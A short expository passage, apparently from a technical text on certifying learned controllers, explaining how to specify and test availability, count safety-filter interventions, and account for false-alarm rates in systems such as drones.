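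Availability is also much easier to test than safety. If a specification allows one false alarm per 100 hours, 300 hours without one would show with 95% confidence that the system meets it. Showing an accident rate of one per billion hours the same way would take 3 billion hours without an accident.

Average availability can mislead, though. A cooling controller that is available 95% of the time may be unavailable on all the hottest days, when it could have saved the most energy. The specification should therefore set an availability figure for each important operating condition. Engineers also need to fix the safety limits before they measure availability, since loosening the limits is the easiest way to raise it.

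For a filter, engineers should count the commands it alters and compare the plant's performance with what the fallback achieves alone. Time in control is the wrong measure because a learned controller can appear to be in control all day while the filter changes most of its commands. If the learned controller and filter together aren't clearly better than the fallback, there is little reason to install the learned controller.

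Frequent fallbacks can affect safety, so they may concern certifiers as well as buyers. Christensen and colleagues note that the collision-warning system now in airliners often gives false alerts, which add to the pilots' workload. If every fallback ends a drone's flight, each false alarm also risks hurting someone. With one false alarm per 100 hours and a 1 in 10,000 chance that a falling drone hurts someone, false alarms alone would cause an injury about once in a million hours. The safety requirements for such a system should therefore include the false-alarm rate.
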